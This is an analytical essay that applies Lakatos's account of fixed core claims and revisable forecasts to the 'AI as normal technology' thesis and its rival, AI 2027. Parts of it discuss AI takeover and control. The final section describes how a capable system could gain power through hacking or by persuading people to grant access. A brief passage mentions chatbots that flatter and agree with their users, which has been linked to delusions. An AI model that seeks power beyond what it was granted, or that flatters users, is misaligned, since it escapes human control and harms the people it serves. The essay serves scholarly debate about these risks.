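# Fixed claims and revisable forecasts in the "AI as normal technology" view

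## The 2025 essay and Lakatos's distinction between fixed and revisable claims

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about dubious and harmful uses of AI, and are expanding the essay into a second book, planned for 2027. Their position, the normal technology view, is that AI's effects will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies (technologies used across most of the economy) and that societies can govern AI by similar means.

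The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, although both changed how people live and work. Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Nobody could have predicted the social effects of cars or social media from the engineering alone, and the spread of AI companions has already surprised most observers. The two wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that the future systems the essay describes come close to artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the mental range of a person, and that such machines belong to science fiction.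 That is a fair complaint about the everyday word, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it for the relation between a technology and a society. They mean how slowly people change their habits to use the technology and how far institutions steer it, so a very strange machine could still be normal in this sense.

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, presents its title statement as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present-day AI is a tool under human control and that comparing it with a human mind explains little about its effects. The prediction is that transformative economic and social effects will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in charge meanwhile. The prescription is to keep treating AI as a tool, avoid drastic interventions, and build resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover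 from them. The essay excludes military AI because the authors thought its secrecy and particular dynamics needed a separate analysis.

Evidence affects these parts differently. The description could be right in 2025 and wrong in 2030, and the prescription depends on judgments about costs and values as well as on the forecast. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but mainly for reasons that have to do with AI not being normal.

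The same critic complains that Narayanan and Kapoor announce a worldview "rather than defending a proposition" and then defend propositions anyway. They do defend propositions, which helps because a reader can check a proposition. But their forecasts are awkward to check because they aim to describe the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median is the midpoint of what a forecaster thinks possible, so a forecaster who gives one expects events to run faster about as often as slower. A somewhat faster outcome therefore does not contradict the essay. Without a stated spread around the midpoint, though, nobody can calculate how much faster would be a serious surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor did try to include predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They also limit how far ahead they look. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial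 Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers, and they decline for the same reason to describe what follows the advanced AI of their own scenario.

The argument uses four recurring terms. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, and *innovation* is the development of products that use them. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, while *diffusion* is the wider social process by which its use grows, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, illustrate these terms with one example. The invention was the large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. One innovation built on it is the AI code editor, a program in which such a model helps to write software. Somebody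 who uses the editor to make a simple app for herself has adopted it. Diffusion is well advanced once so many people do this that they expect software to fit each user.

The slides also pair the stages with different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model, measure methods. "Uplift" studies, which compare people's work with and without a product, measure applications. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the later adjustment. A higher score on a programming test is therefore evidence of progress in invention, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has built a better editor or whether more people use it for more of their work.

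### The rival view

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against the superintelligence view, which holds that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and escape human control. Its best-known scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and others in the same month as the essay. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two teams later wrote together, reports that the AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply to the essay, predicts that this self-improvement loop will start within the next 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about what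 AI cannot do irrelevant. People who hold this view doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to make such systems act as humans intend. They do not claim to know the date, and Kokotajlo and Lifland described their team as highly uncertain when they released the scenario. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but add that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change.

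The AI 2027 team calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The word is associated with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described scientific revolutions as changes of paradigm. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Kuhn's account made these changes resemble religious conversion. He wanted to show that people can use evidence to choose between broad rival outlooks, even if it takes a long time and no single experiment is enough.

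### What a failed prediction refutes

Lakatos set out his answer in a 1970 paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a collection he edited with Musgrave. He was revising the work of Karl Popper, who had asked scientists to state in advance what would make them give up a theory. Lakatos agreed that theories must face tests, but objected that a test almost never applies to one theory alone.

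The logic is short. Let *H* stand for a theory's central claims, *A* for the further assumptions that anyone needs in order to derive a prediction from them, and *O* for the predicted observation:

- If *H* and *A*, then *O*.
- Not *O*.
- Therefore, not both *H* and *A*.

The fault may lie in *H*, in *A* or in both, so the conclusion leaves a choice about which to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that an astronomer cannot predict what the night sky will look like from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone. She must add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and assume that nothing else is pulling on them.

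Lakatos observed that scientists follow a pattern in choosing which claims to revise after a failed prediction. They work within a research programme, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of claims they have decided not to give up when a prediction fails. Around the core is a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, and scientists derive their predictions from the core and the belt together. They treat a failed prediction as evidence against the belt, and adjust or replace its assumptions. The programme also includes hints about how to do this, so its supporters don't make changes at random. For instance, when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, Newton's followers knew to look for another body whose gravity could explain it.

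In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the large bodies in the solar system. Each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory looked near the position Le Verrier had sent him and found Neptune.

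Mercury's orbit also differed from Newtonian predictions. The point where it comes closest to the Sun moves slightly over a hundredth of a degree further each century than Newtonian calculations predict. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same solution, proposing unseen matter, perhaps a planet, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. A few reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them, and the planet does not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra motion without adding a new body.

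In 1859, nobody could have told a good rescue from a bad one by its form. Le Verrier had used the same method twice, and both times he had made a claim that a telescope could disprove. Blaming the belt is therefore not a fault in itself. Lakatos took the point further with an invented case, in which an astronomer cannot find his predicted planet and suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Newton's laws alone never rule out what the observers report.

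The protective belt also includes the theories behind the measurements. In 1815, William Prout suggested that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5. Prout's defenders questioned whether the purified gas was a single substance, and they were partly right, since natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights. A forecast about AI can face the same problem when the contrary evidence is a survey or a test score, because somebody has to show what the number measures.

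### Progress, degeneration and ad hoc repairs

If any core can survive any observation, a stubborn person could defend anything unless some standard limits the repairs. Lakatos's standard is whether a repair leads to new knowledge. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos 1970), an abridged text of the 1970 paper, calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody expected. The series is empirically progressive if observation then bears out some of those predictions. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. The Neptune repair met both, but the Vulcan repair was only theoretically progressive.

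An encyclopedia article, *Lakatos, Imre*, contrasts the discovery of Neptune with a repair that cannot be independently tested. Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist, reconciled fossils with a recent creation by supposing that God had made the rocks with fossils already in them. No independent test is possible because his idea fits any fossil that anyone could dig up. Lakatos criticized Marxism on similar grounds. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms, and when living standards rose, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. He thought that all such explanations came after the events and had led to no successful new prediction.

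Lakatos used the term *ad hoc* for several failings. Here, "ad hoc revision" means the plainest of them, a change that removes a failed prediction without yielding a new one that can be tested. He also applied the term to repairs whose new predictions all fail, which would include Vulcan, and to successful patches unconnected to the programme's governing idea. In the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he gives an example of the last kind from Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr's formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit contained the term *m*², and the measurements disagreed with it. His followers replaced it with *m*(*m* + 1), which fitted the data but had no basis in Bohr's theory.

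A revision is ad hoc if it makes no new prediction that could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast, for example, that AI will continue to spread slowly in tasks where errors are costly or dangerous. Suppose that AI nevertheless took over most medical diagnosis within three years. A defender might answer that diagnosis had never really been a task of that kind, which would save the forecast but predict nothing new. Or she might answer that diagnosis moved quickly because doctors could check each result within minutes. AI should then also spread quickly through other dangerous tasks with quick checks, and slowly through decisions such as parole, where a mistake may take years to show. Researchers could check both predictions. This plain sense of "ad hoc" doesn't require that new predictions have already come true, which makes it practical for an essay only eighteen months old, since few revised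 forecasts have had time to do so.

### Why a core falls to a rival

A long run of failed predictions does eventually count against the core, but Lakatos set strict conditions for giving it up. He wrote, "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." A theory *T* counts as falsified only when someone has proposed another theory, *T′*, that predicts facts *T* makes improbable or forbids. *T′* must also explain everything *T* had successfully explained, and observation must confirm some of its extra predictions.

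His reason is that every theory has unexplained results from the start. Scientists who dropped a theory at the first one would soon have no theories left, and would miss whatever they could still have learned from it. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms and molecules, lagged behind an older approach for decades until its account of the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid put it ahead in 1905. Astronomers had also known for decades that Newton's theory didn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, and they were reasonable to keep the theory anyway. The orbit changed from what Lakatos called "a dull anomaly" into a refutation only when Einstein explained it better.

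It is unclear how strictly Lakatos meant the rule. He also wrote that a core might have to be abandoned once its programme stops anticipating new facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have thought people could reasonably abandon Marxism even if they had no better theory of capitalism's fate. On that reading, people can reasonably stop believing in a programme that no longer anticipates new facts, even if nothing replaces it. Lakatos also allowed that such a programme could recover.

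The uncertainty matters less for AI than it might, because the "normal technology" view already has a rival in AI 2027. An observation helps decide between the two views if one predicted it and the other did not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and AI 2027 agrees, so another more capable model does little by itself to distinguish the views. A sharp speed-up in AI research once AI took it over, followed soon afterwards by abrupt change in the wider economy, would distinguish them. So would several years in which AI did much of its own research while its economic effects still arrived slowly.

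### Sorting the essay's claims

Applying this scheme requires deciding which of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims belong to the core. Three signs of a fixed claim appear in their writing.

The clearest sign that a claim is fixed is that Narayanan and Kapoor call it the core, or an assumption. In their September 2025 guide, they say the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI comes to affect society. They also list among their core premises the rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology settles its own social effects. They named a core only after publishing the essay, but this is consistent with Lakatos's account, since he thought that cores take shape slowly, through trial and error.

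A claim also counts as fixed when the authors say in advance that certain news should not change it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that their argument for slow effects holds even if progress in AI methods can be "arbitrarily sped up". Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. In a section of the guide, they tell readers who were won over by that disappointment that they may not have understood the thesis. Turning down this support is at least consistent with their position that a stronger model should not count against the thesis.

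The remaining mark of a fixed claim is that other claims depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help. From this they conclude that controlling AI is much more tractable than the superintelligence view suggests, and they base predictions about particular skills on the same view of human ability. Without that premise, the conclusion about control would need a new argument.

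A forecast, by contrast, includes a quantity, a period or an observation that would count against it. "On the timescale of decades" is a period. The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, which can be tested by comparing their forecasts. Many of the essay's sentences combine a general claim with a forecast, and it is best to separate the two. The authors make the general claim that people and organisations can change only so fast, and that this limits diffusion, and they derive other claims from it. Their statement that the process will take decades is a forecast. If AI spread through the economy in eight years, the forecast would have failed, and anyone who kept the general claim would have to explain why people had changed so quickly this time.

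Evidence can still count against a claim that is called fixed. Newton's law of gravitation was an empirical claim, and it was wrong. This is easy to forget when reading the guide, where Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. A tautology is true whatever happens, so it predicts nothing, even with a protective belt around it. But they also say that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Two contradictory views cannot both be true by definition, so a view can seem tautological without being so. The causal account has to be judged by the forecasts that people build on it.

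This sorting of claims is an interpretation, and Narayanan and Kapoor might draw the line elsewhere. They present the essay as the statement of a worldview, and by "core" their guide means the gist of their thesis, not something they have decided to keep whatever predictions fail. They also did not set out to found a research programme in physics, where predictions are far more exact than an essay on society could offer. Lakatos would have given them some time, since he thought it cruel to demand strict refutability from the first version of a programme, and they call the essay an initial articulation of their views. But he objected to treating a programme as a worldview, writing, "One must never allow a research programme to become a Weltanschauung" (the German term for a worldview). He worried that people who hold a programme in that way start to use it to decide what counts as an explanation.

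## The central claim: effects come from deployment, not from capability alone

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis that a long causal chain lies between an improvement in what AI can do and a change in society. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so individuals, firms, institutions and policymakers have many points at which they can influence the outcome. They conclude that people can worry less about how fast capability grows and should put more effort into deployment.

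They add that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan gave medical research as an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. New treatments must go through clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI designs the drug. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a limit on product development. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents can't learn from failures until their products fail in real conditions, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

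Some of these limits are firmer than others. Narayanan's keynote also mentions weather forecasting, where chaos theory rules out a precise forecast a year ahead, however good the forecaster is. But a legislature could shorten clinical trials, and a company could give an AI agent control of its bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external. The "should be" matters because some of the limits will last only as long as people choose to keep them.

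Narayanan and Kapoor almost certainly hold this causal account fixed. They write that the core of their thesis includes no specific effect of AI, and that anyone who shares their causal understanding already accepts the thesis. They told readers that GPT-5's disappointing reception shouldn't make anyone more confident in their view, and they likewise say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of it.

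They even count GPT-5 as a kind of success. Hardly anyone had been using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-5 switched between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A release can therefore disappoint people who follow AI capabilities and still bring AI closer to having effects.

A breakthrough in capability does make the evidence of the following years more informative, even if it is no reason to change one's mind on the day. When a mediocre AI has changed little in some profession, it is hard to tell whether the AI isn't good enough at the work or the profession is slow to adopt it. Once the AI is clearly good enough, continued slow change would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and fast change would count against it. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents (systems that carry out tasks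 in many steps), and they plan to turn it into a warning system that shows when agents are capable enough to transform a given field. They write that reaching those thresholds will "much more acutely stress" their claims about barriers.

### A weak and a strong reading

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim, and it may be empty if many readers find it almost tautological. The thesis can be read as either of two claims, and whether it is empty depends on the reading.

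On the weak reading, people must use an AI system before it can affect society. This claim has a few exceptions, but it is still too obvious to support a policy. Even somebody who expects superintelligence within five years can accept it, because a superintelligence would also have to act on the world to change it. One exception is that models have done harm while their developers were still testing them. Another is that people react to what they expect AI to do. In his keynote, Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to build wealth quickly before AI makes their skills irrelevant.

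On the strong reading, AI's large effects arrive slowly enough, and through the actions of enough people, for institutions to steer them. This is an empirical claim that could be false.

Society could fail to steer AI because its effects arrive quickly or because institutions respond slowly. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that after social media's massive effects began, it took well over a decade for research to catch up and policymakers to wake up. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will steer AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted part of this in their April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which said that slow regulation is a problem even if diffusion never speeds up.

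The number of people who can object to a deployment also matters. When a hospital adopts a diagnostic system, regulators, managers, doctors and insurers can each object. The Knight essay also describes a case with far fewer checks, in which one AI agent controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on a catastrophic scale. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could happen, but answer that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident. That may be right, but it means the strong reading depends on how many firms control AI as well as how quickly people adopt it.

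The word "deployed" in the restatement also causes trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor write there that risks arise when AI is deployed. Later in the same guide they insist that deployment is not diffusion, because a company can put a new capability into a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users almost instantly. Together, these statements would allow some risks to arrive almost instantly too. To avoid this, "deployed" in the restatement has to mean sustained use that has become part of how people work and live. That meaning is reasonable for changes in the economy but fits some personal harms less well. The guide says that "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions linked to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, took most observers by surprise. People can talk to a chatbot for hours without any organisation first changing its procedures.

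### What each conclusion depends on

The weak reading is enough to justify paying attention to how people use AI, because if effects come through use, then use is one place to intervene. But it doesn't show that use is the best place, since a government could also act earlier, on the companies that build the models. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and approve of regulators who emphasise use over development, with exceptions such as transparency rules. Their position requires the strong reading, because regulators who wait until AI is in use must still have time to act.

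Their forecast about jobs also depends on the strong reading, particularly its claim about time. They explained why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Before a new capability affects employment, someone has to build products with it, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. In the interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that if this took only a year or two, helping people learn new skills and find new jobs would go "out the window", because nothing could happen fast enough. Governments would then have to prepare for mass joblessness, and anything smaller than a universal basic income would be too small for the problem.

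That admission is useful because it gives a rough duration at which ordinary policy would fail, and that duration is much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor forecast. If the transformation took twelve years, their forecast would look wrong, but retraining and new labour laws might still work. Their policy conclusion could therefore be right even if the forecast they derive it from is wrong.

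In the reply to Thompson, they write that their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability) and on how well society can build resilience. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against a criminal with a capable model because, as they say, an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

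Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting access because they think restrictions would gain only a few months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the best closed ones. They would spend the time and money on measures such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also cite the history of automated tools that search software for vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. These tools have been free to anyone for years, and defenders ended up benefiting, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was rougher than this suggests, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

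This argument is in tension with the one about jobs. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI may also be slow to adopt AI for its own defence, while its attackers face no such delay. Slow adoption protects the hospital's staff from sudden replacement but leaves its computers exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this point when they list hospitals among the under-defended systems at real risk, and when they concede that resilience requires action from many more people than restricting access does. They think the US government has organised such action poorly. This doesn't show that restrictions would work better, but it means the evidence for slow diffusion can't be counted in favour of resilience.

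The remaining major conclusion is that people can keep control of advanced AI without first solving alignment. This depends on having many people between a system and any dangerous power, and on premises about human ability that have little to do with diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely different once readers accept a few basic premises, such as the incoherence or impossibility of superintelligence. A reader can coherently accept one set of arguments without the other. They say Thompson did this, agreeing with them about slow effects on jobs but being far more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

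### The assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies

To conclude from the causal chain that AI's effects will be slow, Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to think the chain will take as long as it did before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they explicitly assume that, despite obvious differences, AI is similar enough to past technologies that well-established patterns should apply to it, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary".

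This puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is exceptional. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the two authors' work for the legal journal Jotwell in June 2026, thinks it belongs there. He calls this perhaps the most important function of the phrase "AI as normal technology", since the other side is predicting something unlike any earlier technological development. This is a sensible starting point, but a burden of proof is only useful if people know what evidence would meet it.

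The history of technology includes so many different outcomes that almost any future short of catastrophe would have a precedent. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists developments that are normal by historical standards, including bubbles, monopolies that require government intervention, the displacement of some jobs by others, early periods of chaos over safety, and arms races between attack and defence. The assumption that AI will resemble past technologies therefore has content only when it refers to a particular pattern. For Narayanan and Kapoor, that pattern is diffusion that takes decades because people and organisations have to change.

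Narayanan and Kapoor don't list evidence that would count against this pattern, but their writings suggest some candidates. The Knight essay says that regulation might fail if AI spread through consequential tasks before regulators could intervene. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of such rapid adoption, even where no regulation applied, and they called the adoption rate a key metric to track.

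Another candidate comes from Narayanan's account of electricity in his keynote. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little at first, and the large gains came after they reorganised the factories. For the same reason, he doubts that AI agents will be "drop-in" replacements for workers. If firms could get most of the possible gain by putting agents into existing jobs and changing nothing else, the comparison with electricity would fail on its most important point.

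In the interview, Mounk also suggested that while old companies may be slow to change, new ones could organise themselves around AI from the start. If such companies took large markets from older rivals within a few years, the economy could change quickly even though most existing organisations had not. Either observation would be specific evidence to the contrary that doesn't depend on a test score.

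Narayanan and Kapoor have already accepted one difference between AI and earlier technologies. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in the guide they write, "We now realize that we were wrong." People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had time to learn, because they had to wait for prices to fall and many had practised at work or at a friend's house before they paid for a connection. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this makes diffusion feel dramatically faster but probably makes it only slightly faster.

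In Lakatos's terms, they changed the protective belt and kept the core. The change has a consequence that researchers can check, so it isn't ad hoc. If access was only a small part of the delay, most people should be slow to use a new capability even when it is available immediately. The guide offers some support for this. Almost a year after OpenAI released its thinking models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reported in 2025 that the figure was below 7% even among paying customers.

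But then GPT-5's automatic switching dramatically raised the use of these models. Part of what had held people back was apparently having to choose a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one release. Narayanan and Kapoor can fit this into their account, because they distinguish between building models and building good products. Even so, the increase makes the 1% figure weak evidence that people's habits change slowly. A developer can remove this kind of obstacle by redesigning a product, so it isn't an external limit in the sense that clinical trials are.

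This reasoning also risks being circular. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they reject the description of AI adoption as rapid, and that this judgment reinforces their assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies. But someone who already holds that assumption will be inclined to read mixed figures as evidence of slow adoption. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree in advance on what to measure, such as how many hours people use AI and for which tasks.

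### The dispute over the word "normal"

The most common objection to the title "AI as Normal Technology" draws on the paper's own comparisons. Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal", even if it took decades. He said he agreed with Narayanan about the speed of the transformation but wasn't sure about its eventual scale.

Narayanan didn't dispute that the change would be large. He said he disagreed with people who expect it within a year or two, and that the normal tools of policymaking, business and human adaptation can work if there is more time. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had already denied that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They ask only that people treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. On this explanation, "normal" describes how people should respond to AI more than it describes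 AI itself. That answers Mounk's objection, but it also means the title sounds more like a description of AI than it is.

Ohm likes the word partly because it is easy to misunderstand. He predicts "constructive misinterpretation" and calls the phrase a "rhetorical shrink ray" that reduces exaggerated claims to their proper size. He also thinks it can unite people who disagree, from critics of racial bias in AI to state legislators. He includes himself in this group, although he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and should say more about how AI strengthens companies that already have too much power. A slogan gains supporters this way, but many of them may have joined for reasons other than the causal account, so their number is weak evidence for it.

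Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects to the word "normal" from the opposite side to most critics. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she argues that calling AI normal places it in a story in which technology always moves towards "progress". She draws on David Noble's *Forces of Production*, a history of industrial automation in the United States, to argue that scientists and engineers follow the interests of corporations and the military while claiming to be independent of them. She wants people to remember that they can refuse a technology.

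Part of this criticism is unfair, because Watters takes "normal" to mean mainstream and mundane, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny at the start of their essay. They also reject technological determinism, and they write that if AI is normal technology, inequality, worse working conditions and concentrated power become far more important risks than catastrophe. But Watters and Ohm do identify a weakness in the strong reading, which is that a long chain gives society many places to intervene only if different people control them. If a few companies build the models, sell the products and influence the regulators, diffusion could take thirty years and still leave most people with little say.

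### How the view could be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that aspects of the framework may eventually need revision, but only beyond the period for which anyone can usefully plan. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. They also warn against mixing their view with that of AI 2027, arguing that each is a coherent account of how technology affects society and that a mixture may contradict itself. They conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong.

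This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that readers can accept their economic arguments without their safety arguments. If the two sets of arguments are largely independent, one can fail without the other, so Narayanan and Kapoor could easily be half wrong, and somebody like Thompson could turn out to be right. Both sets would fail together only if something they share failed, such as the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible.

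It is also unclear how anyone would find out. When the AI 2027 team asks Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They say scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the rival worldview, because their own emphasises that political and institutional choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that the differences between the two camps were "unlikely to be empirically resolved".

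Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to write scenarios is reasonable. A scenario joins many events into one story, and someone who thinks people's choices will decide the outcome has no reason to prefer one story. But they could make a forecast that isn't a story, such as an upper limit on the share of an economy's work that AI agents will do without supervision by 2035. Their belief in slow diffusion implies some such limit, and they can state it even if the outcome depends on those choices. So far, the AI 2027 team has taken the greater risk of being visibly wrong.

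The remark about empirical resolution is probably a prediction about people, because it follows a description of entrenched camps and leads to the conclusion that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus. Elsewhere in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clearly think that evidence can settle important questions. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements removed the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might similarly show whether the true risk is zero.

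Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice also requires some evidence to be decisive. They recommend promoting open models and competition for now, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want policymakers to become more ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. Policymakers can follow this advice only if they know what a changed trajectory would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to specify this, and by September 2025 they had taken part in a few efforts to find indicators that could help decide between the two worldviews.

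### A new condition in 2026

Most of the wording stayed the same in 2026. Narayanan still told Mounk that the effects would take decades, and in his keynote he called the framework a causal model and "not a slogan". Narayanan and Kapoor list the keynote among the foundational essays that contain their framework, so its wording matters even though Narayanan gave it alone.

The keynote does contain one noticeable change. In 2025, the authors had written that their thesis held even if AI became self-improving, and Narayanan had told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would not be an exception to the usual patterns. In July 2026, he described the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. The same condition appears in the first line of his outline for the talk. A similar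 concession had already appeared in the September 2025 footnote, but now it was part of the statement of the thesis.

The effect of the condition depends on what counts as a discontinuity. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes it as something that makes AI's future effects look very different from past effects. On that definition, the charge of tautology is correct, because any failure of the framework would count as a discontinuity. If a discontinuity is an event in a laboratory, such as an AI system building a better successor without human help, the condition has content and would narrow a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor made without it in 2025.

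Narayanan did not limit his conclusion about jobs in the same way. He told the audience that recursive self-improvement is achievable in the lab but won't immediately put people out of work, and that there is "no world in which" a company's decision in a lab will put everyone out of work. The obstacles he named, including unreliable systems, unwritten professional knowledge and regulation, would still take decades to overcome. This commitment is firmer than the condition attached to the framework and easier to test. If a lab achieved recursive self-improvement and mass unemployment followed within a year or two, his prediction about jobs would have failed, even though he had allowed for a discontinuity.

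## Capability, power and control through institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control without alignment starts from a diagram in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The diagram divides the fear of runaway AI into two steps. Rising capability may give AI systems more power, and that power may lead to a loss of human control. Since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep rising, people must either keep capable systems from becoming powerful or keep powerful systems from acting against human interests.

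People who hold the superintelligence view rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a limited role for it, and they think organisations and laws can stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

### What the diagram assumes

The same AI model can have very different amounts of power. On a computer with no network connection, it can only answer the person at the keyboard. If a bank lets it move money, it can ruin people financially. Its capability, meaning what it can do when given a task, is the same in both places, but its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, also depends on access, resources and authority.

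Narayanan and Kapoor support this distinction with human history. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. They conclude that technology made humans powerful, and that debate about AI's effects should focus on who gains power from it instead of how intelligent it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position combines a conceptual claim, an empirical claim and a norm. The conceptual claim is that capability and power are different things, and they appear to hold it fixed. No experiment could refute this distinction, but it would become useless if every gain in capability brought power with it. Hacking and persuasion are two abilities that come close to doing that, because a system that is very good at hacking can obtain access nobody gave it, and one that is very good at persuasion can talk people into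 granting access. Control therefore rests partly on the prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. On hacking, they rely on the claim that better tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers.

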